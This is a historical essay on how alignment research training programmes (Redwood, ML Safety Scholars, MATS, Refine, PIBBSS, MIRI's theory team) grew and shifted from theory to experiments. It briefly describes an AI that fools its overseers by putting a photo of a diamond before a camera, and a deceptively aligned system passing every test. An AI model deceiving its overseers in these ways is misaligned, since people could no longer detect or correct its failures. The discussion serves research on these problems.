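Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited engineers for MIRI, helped start Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, in 2021. Its first large project addressed an old worry in alignment, that a system might fail very rarely but disastrously. The team used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for disaster, and trained a filter to stop a story-writing language model from producing any passage in which someone gets hurt. Paid testers looked for passages that slipped through, and the team retrained the filter on what they found. This roughly doubled the time testers needed to find another failure, but they could still find failures.

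The project needed people who could write training code, organise data and build tools for the testers. Redwood could hire for those skills without asking anyone to study decision theory or the Löbian obstacle. By 2022 MIRI was recommending Redwood to people who had neither new alignment ideas nor the experience to lead a large project, because Redwood was "much more hungry for engineers".

In January 2022 Redwood also ran the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, a three-week course in Berkeley where people who could already program built language models from their basic parts. A second followed that summer. Participants learned to reproduce known results, much as MIRI's retraining grants had paid a few individuals to teach themselves to do. Like Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points, the bootcamp's exercises had right answers, but they taught skills that any company training AI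 models would pay for, so a participant who never found a job in alignment had lost very little.

### ML Safety Scholars

Redwood's bootcamp took competent programmers. In the summer of 2022 the Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks, ran ML Safety Scholars for people at an earlier stage, mostly undergraduates. The online program lasted about ten weeks and covered machine learning, deep learning and then safety research. Thomas Woodside, who managed it, received over 450 applications and admitted just over 100 students. The program paid students $500 a week, or $4,500 in all, and most graduates said they would not have taken part without the money.

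Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out. Woodside had told applicants to expect 30 to 40 hours of work a week, but many assumed he was exaggerating. Women were considerably more likely to leave than men, and more often left because of other commitments or personal, family or health reasons. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which surprised him, and he thought the stipend had probably encouraged it.

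Every graduate answered an anonymous survey, because Woodside paid the final stipend only to those who did. Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. Almost half had spent more than 30 hours a week on the course. The survey left out the 41 students who dropped out, who probably liked the course less, and it measured opinions and effort rather than research. Woodside planned to ask students later what they had gone on to do.

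Finding teachers was much easier than it had been for MIRI. The programme offered 16 office hours a week, two from each teaching assistant, so there were about eight assistants for more than 100 students. Woodside had expected good assistants to be hard to recruit and was pleasantly surprised. They mainly had to know machine learning, as thousands of graduate students already did, whereas in 2014 only a few people in the world could have helped students with logical uncertainty. But the machine learning content left less time for safety research, because students found the deep learning so hard that they spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three. They read some conceptual work each week, such as Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, but nobody asked them to produce any.

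### How MATS moved away from theory

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS) with a six-week trial in late 2021, because it wanted more people to work on alignment theory. Hubinger, who had interned at MIRI three years earlier, did all the mentoring. In the last part of the trial, as a first task in theory, each participant explained and extended an existing piece of research that Hubinger had picked, usually an Alignment Forum post. SERI expected the trial to produce 10 to 15 posts.

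SERI (2022) still described alignment research as pre-paradigmatic when it advertised the next cohort, and it hoped to support many agendas in case some failed. It disagreed with MIRI about why there were so few researchers. SERI thought many people had enough talent but lacked contacts, peers, financial security or a willingness to take risks. It offered up to $22,000 for the summer and paid for housing. Like MIRI, it was short of supervisors, whose time it called its limiting constraint. It said it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

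That cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, who came from groups including OpenAI, MIRI and EleutherAI. MATS's page on the cohort features two experimental projects, one on the odd strings that Rumbelow and Watkins found and the other on how small neural networks learn a kind of abstract arithmetic. These are a poor sample of the fellows' work, since MATS presumably chose projects that had become well known. Still, some fellows in the first full cohort evidently ran experiments, although the programme had "theory" in its name.

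The change is clearer in the choice of mentors. For the winter of 2022, SERI (2022) listed the theorists Soares, Kosoy, Critch and Wentworth alongside Nanda, Hendrycks, Owain Evans and others who mostly ran experiments. Seven of that winter's mentors had once been visitors or interns at MIRI, so MIRI's events had at least helped to supply mentors for the next generation. SERI MATS (2023) did not list Soares, Kosoy or Critch for the following summer, though Kosoy returned the next winter. The new mentors that summer included Ethan Perez, who tested language models for harmful behaviour.

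By the winter of 2023–24, experimental work dominated. In the discussion of the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, a MATS organiser reported that 44% of scholars worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and 17% on oversight and control. Another 8%, about five of the 63 scholars, worked on agent foundations, and 3% on formal verification. MATS thought it had too much of one kind of interpretability and planned to move places to evaluations, oversight and control, which were also mainly experimental.

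MATS seems to have moved away from theory gradually. It chose mentors first and then let them pick scholars to suit their projects, so each change in the mentors changed what newcomers did. Experimental mentors were also easier to replace. Rumbelow, for example, was a fellow in 2022 and a mentor by the winter of 2023–24. The programme's name changed along with its work. By 2024 MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. By 2026 it stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, and theory was one track among several.

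| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 429 |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 1,184 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 2,203 |

The number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows. In 2022 there were more than four fellows for each mentor, and by 2026 there was nearly one mentor for each fellow. In the winter of 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking on another fellow would slow their own projects.

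### Mentors from the laboratories

The companies that build language models became steadily more involved. In the summer of 2026 the largest group of MATS mentors, known as the megastream, recruited jointly. At the start of the programme Anthropic ran a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere, including Hubinger and Shlegeris, pitched projects. Fellows tried some out for about a week and then listed their preferences, and from the second week each had a project with a mentor. Experienced researchers were now competing to offer problems to newcomers, who in 2014 had to find their own if they hoped to work on agent foundations.

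The same group was called the Anthropic Stream in MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme. MATS writes that its projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, and that its fellows often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. Anthropic has also run its own fellowship, announced in late 2024, which gives fellows a stipend, a computing budget and a mentor on its staff.

These arrangements solve several of MIRI's recruiting problems. The employer can watch someone work on one of its own questions for months before deciding whether to hire them, as MIRI did with its interns. The work is usually public, so a fellow who gets no offer still has a paper. Critics in the discussion of the MATS retrospective pointed out that the companies' interests shape what newcomers learn to study, and that some newcomers may be aiming at prestige or a high salary. MATS answered that only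 3.7% of surveyed alumni worked on making AI more capable.

### Getting in by 2026

Programmes now offer more places but accept a smaller share of applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 1,184 completed applications for the summer of 2024, 1,454 for the summer of 2025 and 2,210 for the summer of 2026. For the summer of 2026, MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 applicants left after duplicates were removed, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). That is 5.7%, compared with 15% in the winter of 2023–24 and slightly under 18% at MIRI's 2018 summer programme, which had about a quarter as many places.

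The number of places in theory is harder to determine, because applicants could tick several tracks. Of the 126 people with offers, 36 (29%) had ticked theory and 107 had ticked the empirical track, so at least 17 had ticked both. At most 19 (15%) had ticked theory without the empirical track, so the share of places in theory was probably well below 29%. Some of the theory was also about neural networks. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, took fellows who were strong in mathematics to work on explaining how such networks behave.

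MATS says that applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety, but *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with its co-director Ryan Kidd from shortly before the January 2026 deadline, describes some tangible research output as effectively a requirement. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from another research fellowship, ERA, lists seven people in its technical safety track. At least five had already taken or taught a safety course, held another fellowship or done safety research elsewhere. One had a doctorate in alignment and had been through two earlier fellowships, including MATS. Only two or three of the seven were clearly newcomers, with little or no earlier alignment research.

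A newcomer in 2026 typically starts with a course or bootcamp, produces a small piece of work and then applies for a fellowship. This takes longer than applying to one programme, but every step has a syllabus or a deadline, and other people have taken it before. The independent researchers of 2019, such as Wentworth, had to work out the steps themselves.

Most people who get in stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished its programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and MATS (2026) gives 80% for those who finished before 2025. Both figures come from the programme's own publicity, and "security" may include a good deal of work that the early alignment researchers would not have recognised as part of their field. In a separate survey, MATS (2026) found that about 68 of the 106 respondents whose cohort it could identify had published something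 since their fellowship, though people who have done well are more likely to answer such surveys.

Some of this would have happened without MATS. Up to 37% of the scholars in the winter of 2023–24 said that they would otherwise have been doing alignment research, most of them without a mentor. When the programme asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some of the value of a fellowship came from giving employers evidence about people they could not judge directly.

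Estimates of the whole field are less precise. MATS estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers in early 2024, compared with 100 to 277 in the 2022 forum count. By mid-2026, MATS alone had 527 alumni. If 75% to 80% of them were working on safety or security, that would be roughly 400 people from one programme, more than the upper figure in the 2022 count for all of technical alignment.

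### New work, money and attention

Money and public interest grew in the same years, so the new kind of work cannot explain all of this. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early expansion. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records three grants totaling $1,008,127 for the second MATS cohort alone, or about $32,500 for each of the 31 fellows.

MIRI's history suggests that money alone was not enough. MIRI spent about $19,000 on each of its nine interns in 2018. At that rate, 31 interns would have cost just under $600,000, which it could have afforded from that year's donations. But it lacked supervisors and enough work that an intern could do.

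Public attention can't explain why the change began either. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made language models famous, at the end of November 2022. By then Redwood had run two bootcamps, more than 450 people had applied to ML Safety Scholars, and the first full MATS cohort had finished. Demand for places already existed in 2018, when MIRI turned away more than 140 people from its summer programme and few people outside the field had heard of alignment.

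Attention probably explains much more of what happened later. MATS was already mostly experimental in the winter of 2023–24, when it had 429 applicants. Two and a half years later it had five times as many for the same general kind of work. Some of the rise may reflect a simpler application form, since applicants in 2023 had to answer difficult questions for each mentor. MATS's growing reputation and the salaries at AI companies must also have helped.

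MATS offers the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because its theorists and experimenters get similar stipends and housing and the same reputational benefit. In the summer of 2026, 5.2% of the 687 people who selected theory got an offer, as did 6.4% of the 1,683 who selected the empirical track. Theory had plenty of applicants and was only slightly harder to get into. The main difference was the number of places, which depended on how many mentors each field could supply. This fits the view that the new kind of work mattered mainly because it made useful tasks and supervisors easier to find. But MATS also chose its mentors partly by what it and its funders thought would reduce risk, so the number of theory places also reflects their opinion of theory.

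The effects of language models and of money cannot be separated completely, since experiments cost money that theory did not. For its winter 2027 fellowship, MATS (2026) offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, for technical work, up to $16,000 a month for computing. Without large grants and company budgets, many of these first projects would have been impossible. Language models also helped attract that money, because funders and companies were more willing to pay for research on systems that already existed. A reasonable reading is that language models allowed the field to use many more beginners, while money and attention determined how many it took in.

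As of October 2026, AI systems write much of the code that a first experiment needs, and this may narrow the route again. On RE-Bench, agents built on models from 2024 scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and twice as high with 32, but current systems are much stronger, so that lead has probably shrunk or gone. Agents are best at short, well-specified jobs with a clear score, which are the jobs that made experiments suitable for beginners. A mentor with an hour a week to spare may prefer to give such a job to an agent. But a beginner with a good idea and little engineering experience can now test it without first learning to build everything. In its call for 2027, MATS invites technical researchers with no machine learning background if they can show strong reasoning. The number of places had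 not fallen by the summer of 2026. If the work left for newcomers is mostly choosing questions and judging answers, though, they will need research taste sooner, and programmes have not found a reliable way to test for that.

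## Whether easier entry drew people away from the conceptual problems

In the winter of 2023–24, about five of the 63 scholars at MATS worked on agent foundations. That was a small share, but MIRI had only seven research fellows at the end of 2016, so the number of newcomers to theory had not obviously fallen. Experiments drew people away only if some newcomers who could have worked on the conceptual problems chose something easier.

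John Wentworth believed that easier entry had drawn most of the field away from the conceptual problems. In 2021 he had presented the lack of a shared framework as an attraction of the field. By late 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wrote that he had hoped researchers would settle on good problems and then progress much faster, and that this hope was "basically dead". He compared most safety researchers to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

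### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth started from the claim that a few hard problems could decide whether humanity survives, and that most researchers work on easier ones that hardly bear on them. He did not defend this claim because, he said, a proper defence would have taken hundreds of pages. He linked to other essays instead and asked readers to argue about it there. He then offered an explanation of how the field could have ended up this way.

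One explanation is that newcomers turned to easier questions partly because they saw nowhere to start on the hard ones. In one imagined example, a newcomer called Carol takes up eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. For example, an AI might guard a diamond that people watch through a camera. If the AI puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the picture looks the same whether or not the diamond is still there. People can't notice the failure and correct it, and training that scores the AI on the picture will reward the trick. Carol wonders for a few seconds whether some method could work without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier question.

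Wentworth called this "flinching away" and thought people came up with reasons for it afterwards. Carol may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part later. He thought she usually does not ask herself whether the easier work helps, because the people around her act as if it does.

The field could drift towards easy problems even if nobody flinched from the hard ones. Two more invented newcomers, Alice and Bob, have similar computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He has a small result to show, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress but can hardly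 measure whether it matters. Wentworth pointed out that this process would fill a field with easy problems even if those were the right ones to work on.

He thought AI companies made the same kind of choice. An executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI consults two respected safety thinkers. One says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other's views can be stretched to allow racing, so the company adopts them as its safety strategy.

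Finally, Wentworth blamed recruitment. Effective altruism student clubs mostly supplied ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, and he thought it took roughly the skill of a physics postdoc to see how to start on the core problems. He did not mean that people needed the degree, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaced years of technical study. He wanted the field to recruit physicists and give them a community mostly separate from everyone else.

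The point about recruitment weakens the charge that experiments drew people away. If a typical newcomer could not have made progress on ELK, the field lost little theory when that person took up interpretability. Alice did not move to experiments, and she would presumably have given up on ELK even if language models had never existed. The main loss would be the smaller group who could have made progress but were drawn to other work, along with the money and prestige that followed them. Wentworth did not estimate how many such people there were.

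### What his critics answered

In a later review on LessWrong, one user argued that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was correct prioritisation, since people should consider where they can make progress. The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS scholars. Another disliked the whole approach of explaining disagreement by defects in other people's thinking. That is a fair complaint about Carol, because the theory treats any reason she gives for her choice as a rationalisation, so nothing she says could count against it. A third reviewer found many parts insightful, but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, without aiming at the central problem.

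A more substantial reply is that theorists may be wrong about their concepts and need data to find out. Thomas Kwa (2023), in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, compared alignment to biology in the 1940s and 1950s, when people tried to work out from first principles how traits are inherited. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-copying machine inside a simulated world and reasoned that heredity must be digital so that errors could be corrected. He got no further, and the structure of DNA came from X-ray data. After a reader replied, Kwa added that the history was more complicated. He also noted that neuroscientists long to measure individual neurons, which researchers can already do in an artificial network. The example also partly supports theory, since von Neumann was right about an important fact before anyone had the X-ray images.

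Others argue that researchers should study the kind of system people are building. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* observes that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and expects researchers to align such systems in the same way. If advanced AI descends from today's language models, a training method that works on them might carry over directly, whereas a theory of ideal reasoners needs a further step before anyone can use it. But the method might not carry over. As Hubinger argued about deceptive alignment, a misaligned system that understood its situation might pass every test people could run on it.

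The early theorists' record also supports the critics' case. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI had made limited progress by 2016, and in early 2024 MIRI wrote that the field, including MIRI, had achieved little compared with what was needed. But MIRI also criticized the experimenters, most of whom it thought were working on side issues or assuming away the main difficulties.

*What just happened?* criticizes experimental work more harshly, arguing that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable over the past decade and that their "pragmatic" approach helped the three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety. MATS's figure of 3.7% of alumni working on capabilities does not rebut this charge, which is about the effects of alignment research itself. If the charge is right, some newcomers who chose experiments left the hard problems to others and also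 did harm.

Not all theorists share Wentworth's view either. He praised ILIAD, a theory conference, as a gathering of people who saw ways to approach the core problems. One of its organisers was flattered by the praise but ambivalent, and called sparse autoencoders exciting and research on debate vitally important.

### Kosoy's diagnosis and MIRI's change of strategy

Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI had funded for years, agreed that theorists needed a community of their own but thought Wentworth had left out MIRI's history. MIRI had developed and promoted agent foundations, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Its extreme pessimism also gave newcomers little reason to join, since anyone who shared it would expect to fail whatever they did, and so might as well assume that MIRI was wrong and work on something else.

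Kosoy did not think the approach had received a fair trial. She credited MIRI with solid contributions but also described an echo chamber, poor organisation and too little interest in earlier research, especially learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. She pointed out that reviewers had made that criticism in 2016. She wanted the field to combine mathematical theory with experiments designed to test it. She agreed that most contributors should know at least as much as someone with a doctorate, though not necessarily in physics. Her own programme had room for strong mathematicians who could make progress on fairly concrete problems without contributing much philosophy.

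The timing fits her account. In 2020 MIRI admitted that its newer research had largely failed, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MATS moved towards experiments over the next two years. But useful language models became available in the same period, so the timing fits both explanations. Hundreds of MATS applicants still selected theory in 2026, so newcomers had not given up on it. MIRI's pessimism may have had more effect on mentors and funders, who decide how many places there are.

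In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI planned to continue some alignment research but thought it less likely than before that the work would succeed in time. In a poll in late 2023, its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence.

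Agent foundations had already shrunk at MIRI, which described its support for the programme in 2021 and 2022 as smaller-scale. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment. One person at MIRI publicly disagreed with the new priorities and argued that MIRI was best at research. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. By 2026, a newcomer who wanted to study agent foundations under Abram Demski applied to MATS.

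### A year on a MIRI theory project

Before that change, MIRI tried once more to bring in new theorists. From September 2022, Kwa worked with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett under Soares's loose supervision. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Apart from Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, no one in the group had more than a year and a half of research experience.

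The team began with what Soares called the sharp left turn, the possibility that an AI system's abilities will extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not. They then moved on to idealised models of how a mind pursues goals. They usually spent a few days to a few months on an approach before dropping it as intractable or irrelevant.

Gillen described an attempt he considered fairly typical. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. For example, an agent that wants a warm room should still want the same thing after learning that heat is the motion of molecules. Gillen built his agent around a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and how they affect one another, so that the agent could replace one part of the net with a more detailed version, usually without changing the goal. Barnett noticed that this agent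 could not plan to gather evidence. To fix that, the agent had to model its own future planning, which led the team back to Vingean reflection and logical induction. They had learned why earlier researchers cared about those problems, but had found nothing that others didn't already know.

Soares met the team about one week in six, for around four hours a day. Assuming five-day weeks, that averages a little more than three hours a week, about what Demski's fellows at MATS get. But Soares's team could wait more than a month to hear that an idea was going nowhere, while Demski's fellows hear within days. Kwa thought a short weekly meeting would have been better, though Soares had said it would be more demanding for him and had warned from the start that his time would be limited. Barnett thought the team often lost months to work that Soares did not consider promising.

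Kwa also found Soares hard to talk to. Soares used unfamiliar analogies and became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, which made the team less willing to disagree with him. He also kept most of his detailed ideas private because he thought they might help people build more capable AI. Team members could share their own ideas, but because the project's purpose was to learn how Soares thought, it was hard to tell which ideas were entirely theirs, and in practice they shared very little.

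MIRI's deconfusion method, as Kwa understood it, was to find two conflicting intuitions and work through examples until the conflict disappeared. The team practised on free will, using the example of Asher, who drives past a cliff and feels able to swerve but doesn't. In a deterministic universe, Asher could not have swerved. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could". He felt more competent at analysing a conflict once he had one, but never learned how Soares found promising ones.

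By March 2023 Kwa had concluded that the project was not producing enough concrete problems, and he went down to quarter time. Afterwards he looked for work in interpretability and AI control, where he expected to find out sooner whether an idea was good. Under Wentworth's model he would count as someone who turned to easier problems, but he had first spent a year on the hard ones.

Kwa's teammates did not all agree with him. Gillen said the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but that he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He found the complaint about concrete problems odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was the skill they were there to learn. Kwa answered that people learn best when they succeed at least half the time, and the team had succeeded far less often than that. Another member was still excited about a direction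 he had started in June, which he said would not have happened without Soares. Barnett's view was between Kwa's and Gillen's. He valued what he had learned, but wondered whether the technical side was too hard and they should do communications and politics instead, which is roughly what MIRI then decided to do.

People with the same mentor and the same problems therefore reached quite different verdicts, partly because they differed in how comfortable they were with a question nobody had yet made precise. The case doesn't show that agent foundations was hopeless for beginners, because the team had slow feedback, secrecy and little experience all at once. Kwa still thought they would have done worse without Soares.

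### Refine and PIBBSS

Two programmes from the same period tried to improve on this kind of arrangement. One was Refine, an incubator started by the alignment company Conjecture with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture (2022) thought that the conceptual field was hard to enter and that the available mentoring favoured a few existing directions. Refine offered a little teaching and a lot of feedback on participants' own ideas. It aimed to produce more people like Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy, each with a radically different agenda.

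Five people took part in Refine between August and October 2022. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, a retrospective by Adam Shimi, two ended up pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically new ones; one was still developing an agenda; one had found an opportunity in field-building; and one wanted to learn more first. Shimi scored this as zero out of five. He was happy with much else, including about 25 Alignment Forum posts and several researchers' reports that participants understood the alignment problem deeply, though some participants had already been working in the field.

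Shimi blamed the way he had run the programme. He had advertised mainly to effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were too alike, and he had not selected hard enough for people who could generate ideas and cope with working alone. He now thought participants should begin with an overview of existing work and practise finding flaws in models of alignment. He did not run a second cohort, partly because MATS was expanding. He had also come to doubt that creating new researchers was the right goal, because it left the hard question of how to solve alignment to somebody else.

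Shimi's standard for Refine was very strict. By that standard, Garrabrant would have failed too, because three months after his first post on logical uncertainty he was working on a proposal that he later abandoned. Another researcher familiar with the programme considered it more successful than Shimi did, arguing that most good newcomers will produce variations on existing approaches. The same researcher thought the programme was clearly too short.

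The PIBBSS fellowship recruited researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran it, accepted 18 fellows for the summer of 2023 and paired most of them with one of 11 mentors. The typical fellow was finishing or had recently finished a doctorate, and had about three years more research experience than the 2022 fellows. The fellows worked remotely for the first half, then together in Prague for six weeks. Each submitted three reports on their goals, plans and progress, and the programme ended with public talks.

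Some fellows worked on the old problems of agent foundations. Martín Soto studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. He looked for an algorithm with a list of desirable properties and tried to establish which of them conflict. His algorithm had many of these properties but lacked some important ones. One mentor reported learning a theorem about when an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. Cecilia Wood examined agents that can rewrite their own goals.

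Others did not work on theory, even though the programme had no particular focus on machine learning. At least four of the 18 studied language models, and a law professor wrote about using liability for accidents to reduce the risks of AI. Nora and Dusan were much more excited about the research than they had been the year before, and thought they had brought more people into AI safety who would not otherwise have come. They thought the written reports had improved the output. They let a few especially promising fellows work without a mentor and thought this had essentially worked well, so supervision may matter less to people who already know how to do research.

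PIBBSS came close to testing Wentworth's proposal to recruit people with the skills of a postdoc, though few of its fellows seem to have been physicists. The fellows produced conceptual work in three months, which Refine's participants and the MIRI team found much harder. The PIBBSS organisers did not report how many fellows were still working on conceptual problems a year later.

Theorists have had more opportunities since then. PIBBSS helped organise a workshop on agent foundations and began hosting full-time research affiliates in January 2024. By mid-2026 AFFINE had held its first alignment seminar, an intensive retreat where participants mostly taught each other and looked for new ways to frame the problem. These events are more like MIRI's 2013 workshops than a machine learning course, and it is too early to say what their participants will do next.

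### How far the periods can be compared

A newcomer to theory in 2023 had advantages that Garrabrant lacked. PIBBSS had far more mentors than MIRI had researchers in 2013. "Embedded Agency" and the paper on learned optimisation had explained the main problems in fairly plain language, and grant-makers were used to funding unknown people. If PIBBSS did better than MIRI's early workshops, any of these differences could be the reason, as could its fellows' greater experience. The programmes also judged their results differently, with Refine counting radically new agendas and PIBBSS relying mainly on surveys and its organisers' impressions.

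The comparison is more useful where the later programmes failed despite these advantages. Refine's participants had money and feedback but did not develop original agendas in three months, and the MIRI team spent a year with one of the field's leading theorists without getting a result, so some of the difficulty must lie in the subject itself. But the fellowships may also have been too short. Garrabrant took two years and eight months to get from his first post to the idea behind logical induction, while a MATS, Refine or PIBBSS fellowship lasted about three months at most. PIBBSS's affiliates, some of whom were once fellows, may have closer to that much time.
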